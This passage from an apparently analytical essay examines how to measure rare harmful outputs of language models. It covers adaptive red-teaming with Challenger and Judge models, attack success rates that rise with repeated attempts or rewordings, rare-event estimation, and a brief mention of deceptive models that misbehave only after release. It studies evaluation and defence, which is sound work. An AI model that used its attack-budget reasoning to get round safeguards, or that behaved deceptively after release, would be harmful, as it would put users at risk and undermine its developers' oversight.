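On the same benchmark cases, adaptive testing found a higher failure rate than replaying the original prompts for every Target with a baseline. Zhang and colleagues warn that neither the failure rates nor the share of tests in each category estimates how common failures are in real use. Their own results show why, because the failure rate of one Target, Kimi K2.6, varied widely when they tried seven models as Challenger and seven as Judge. It was 8.1 per cent with Gemini 3.1 Pro as Challenger and Claude Opus 4.8 as Judge, and 77 per cent with GPT-5.5 as Challenger and Gemini as Judge. With the original prompts, it was between 0 and 5.5 per cent.

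The choice of Challenger accounted for 73.9 per cent of the variation in these rates and the choice of Judge for 5.6 per cent. The rest depended on which Challenger was paired with which Judge, because the Judge's verdicts determine what the Challenger tries next.

A longer search doesn't solve this problem. With GPT-5.5 as Challenger, the seven failure rates changed by at most 1.5 percentage points over the last 60 of 285 tests, but settled at values from 27.7 to 77 per cent. A tester who ran only one of these searches could easily mistake its steady rate for a property of Kimi.

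In a separate check, six other models reviewed 282 verdicts from a run in which Kimi played all three roles, and agreed with 98.9 per cent of them. This supports those verdicts, but the check didn't include the harder tests that GPT-5.5 wrote. The reviewers also saw the original verdict before they finished, which may have influenced them.

Comparisons between attack methods have similar problems. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that attack success rates are often not comparable or measure the wrong thing. For example, a method with a 1 per cent chance of success on each independent attempt has a success rate of 1 per cent if each request gets one attempt, but about 63 per cent if each gets 100 attempts and one success is enough.

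CART's ranking of failures also doesn't account for how likely the prompts are. It combines severity, how widely the harm could spread, reproducibility and the Judge's confidence. A failure that depends on a prompt nobody would send can therefore outrank a slightly milder one that users encounter every day.

The variety of failures is equally hard to judge from their number. In one 99-round run, CART spent 58 of the last 87 rounds on the two weakest categories. CART tells the Challenger to vary features such as language and format, and to record what it changed. This prevents near-copies but doesn't show how many weaknesses the run found. The coverage measure used for vehicles would require a sample of failures from ordinary use, which CART doesn't have.

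### How rare is a rare reply?

Research on rare outputs starts from a chosen distribution of inputs instead of a search. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) used tiny models with one, two or four layers and artificial inputs, such as random sequences of Spanish tokens. The rare event was the model ranking a particular token as the most probable next token. They used 4.3 billion random inputs to establish the true probabilities, which were between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, then gave each estimation method 65,536 runs of the model.

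Importance sampling was the most accurate. A second approach records the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs, splits each into two parts, and recombines parts from different inputs as if they were independent. It was less accurate than importance sampling but better than random sampling. Because it doesn't look for inputs that trigger the event, it can give an estimate even when no search finds one.

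Wu and Hilton point out that any red-teaming method can be used for importance sampling if the tester can calculate the weights p/q, where p is the probability that a user would send a given prompt and q is the probability that the method would generate it. When a language model writes the attacks, the tester can calculate q from the probability the model computes for each token, but still needs p.

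Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that for the rarest events, searching over inputs often gives an estimate of exactly zero. They applied multilevel splitting to the activations instead. When overestimates and underestimates counted equally, splitting did better than recombining activations on two of three small models and about the same on the third. When underestimates counted as much worse, recombining could do better because it tends to overestimate, which is the safer error for a release decision.

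The same prompt can produce different replies because the model normally chooses tokens at random according to their probabilities. Angell and colleagues sent five models 313 harmful requests. For each request, they first took one reply by always choosing the most probable token, and then took 10,000 replies by choosing tokens at random.

| Model | Requests with a harmful reply: one attempt | After 10,000 random replies |
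|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A single harmless reply is therefore very weak evidence that a prompt is safe. False alarms could explain some of the increase, since a judge that wrongly flags one reply in 10,000 would flag 63 per cent of harmless requests at least once. But the same judge flagged only 17.9 per cent of requests for Olmo, so false alarms probably explain little of the rise to 74 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B, unless Llama's replies are harder to judge.

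To avoid drawing 10,000 replies, Angell and colleagues sampled from a deliberately less safe version of each model and reweighted the results. Their estimates matched those from direct sampling, with 10 to 20 times fewer replies. The method requires access to the model's weights, and direct sampling could only confirm probabilities down to about 1 in 10,000. Their table also contains an estimate of 5 × 10⁻¹² for one request, which should be treated with the same caution as the braking system's 5 × 10⁻¹⁵.

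### From a test set to a billion queries

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a small set of test prompts to predict how likely the worst prompt in a much larger set is to produce an unwanted output. They measure the probability p of that output for each test prompt, then extrapolate from the highest values. The extrapolation uses a pattern from extreme value theory, in which −ln p for the worst prompt shrinks by about the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold.

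Suppose the worst prompt in 100 typically produces the output with probability p = 10⁻⁶, and the worst in 1,000 with p = 10⁻⁴. This tenfold increase in prompts cuts −ln p by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If each further tenfold increase also cuts it by a third, −ln p falls to 4.1 for the worst prompt in 100,000, which should then produce the output about 1.7 per cent of the time.

In tests with requests about dangerous substances, forecasts for 90,000 prompts based on 900 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86 per cent of the time. To save computation, Jones and colleagues mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which misses other ways of giving the same information. They also assumed that users' prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts.

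This assumption matters a great deal. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) used multilevel splitting to estimate how often a prompt leads to a reply of 20,000 tokens or more. It used a second model to turn random numbers into 40-token prompts. Changing that second model changed some estimates by up to a factor of a hundred. For Nemotron-Nano-9B, the estimate was 55 per cent with one second model and 0.9 per cent with another.

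These prompts are also unlike ordinary requests. When Eshra and colleagues sent them to Claude Sonnet 4.6, the provider's safety filter blocked 73 per cent. They therefore present their probabilities as a way to compare models on the same prompts, not as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in use.

The problem is smaller when the task defines the distribution. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) used the cross-entropy method on templates for mathematics problems to measure error rates between 0.01 and 0.1 per cent, with a relative standard error of about 1 per cent. Among models that were all more than 99.9 per cent accurate, error rates differed by a factor of up to 2.4.

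For general use, the best available distribution is a record of real conversations. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI take the openings of past conversations, have a new model write the next reply in each, and count the bad replies. This gives them a forecast that they can compare with what happens after release. In tests with GPT-5 models, the method correctly predicted the direction of error trends 92 per cent of the time, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*.

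This is an open-loop test, so it can't show where a conversation with the new model would have led. It also has limited power to detect rare behaviour. By the rule of three, 100,000 replayed conversations without a harmful reply would still be compatible with 30,000 harmful replies in a billion. OpenAI acknowledges that user conversations are private, so outside researchers usually can't run the test on the same data. Williams and colleagues found that WildChat, a public collection of conversations, was a useful starting point but no substitute for representative records.

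### When someone is trying to cause the failure

Attackers deliberately look for a language model's weaknesses, whereas rain occurs regardless of a detector's weaknesses. An attacker who finds a harmful prompt can reuse it and share it with others, so it hardly matters that ordinary users would send it once in a billion conversations. Wu and Hilton similarly warn that deliberate attacks can make rare inputs common. On this view, red-teamers should look for the worst prompt, regardless of its likelihood.

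This is a good argument for some kinds of harm, but likelihood still matters for failures that nobody intends, such as a model inventing a fact or deleting the wrong file. Jones and colleagues add that a search can find cases too rare to ever come up, and can miss others because it varied the wrong thing or got stuck. An engineer who fixes only the failures caused by the worst prompts found may leave the common failures in place.

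Attackers also have limited time and money, so probability still matters, though under a different distribution. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, an attacker needs about 1/p attempts on average. A probability of 1 in 10,000 gives little protection against someone who can automate the attempts, but 1 in a billion might be enough. An attacker who learns from failures can succeed in far fewer attempts. Choosing among just 25 rewordings was enough to raise the request's success rate from 1 in 5,000 to 45 per cent.

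Wu and Hilton suggest a distribution broad enough to give every possible input some probability, including inputs that would make a deceptive model misbehave only after release. But these probabilities can be extremely small. Their models have a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, so if all 20-token prompts are equally likely, each has a probability of about 10⁻⁹⁴. They tested their methods only on probabilities down to 10⁻⁹.

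The car industry can treat accidental failures and attacks separately, because ISO 21448 leaves attacks to other standards. A language model receives ordinary requests and attacks through the same text box, so its developer needs to measure both how often ordinary use leads to harm and how much effort a capable attacker needs to cause it. A red-team success rate with a stated budget helps measure that effort. If the search finds nothing, the result applies only to attackers no better than that search.
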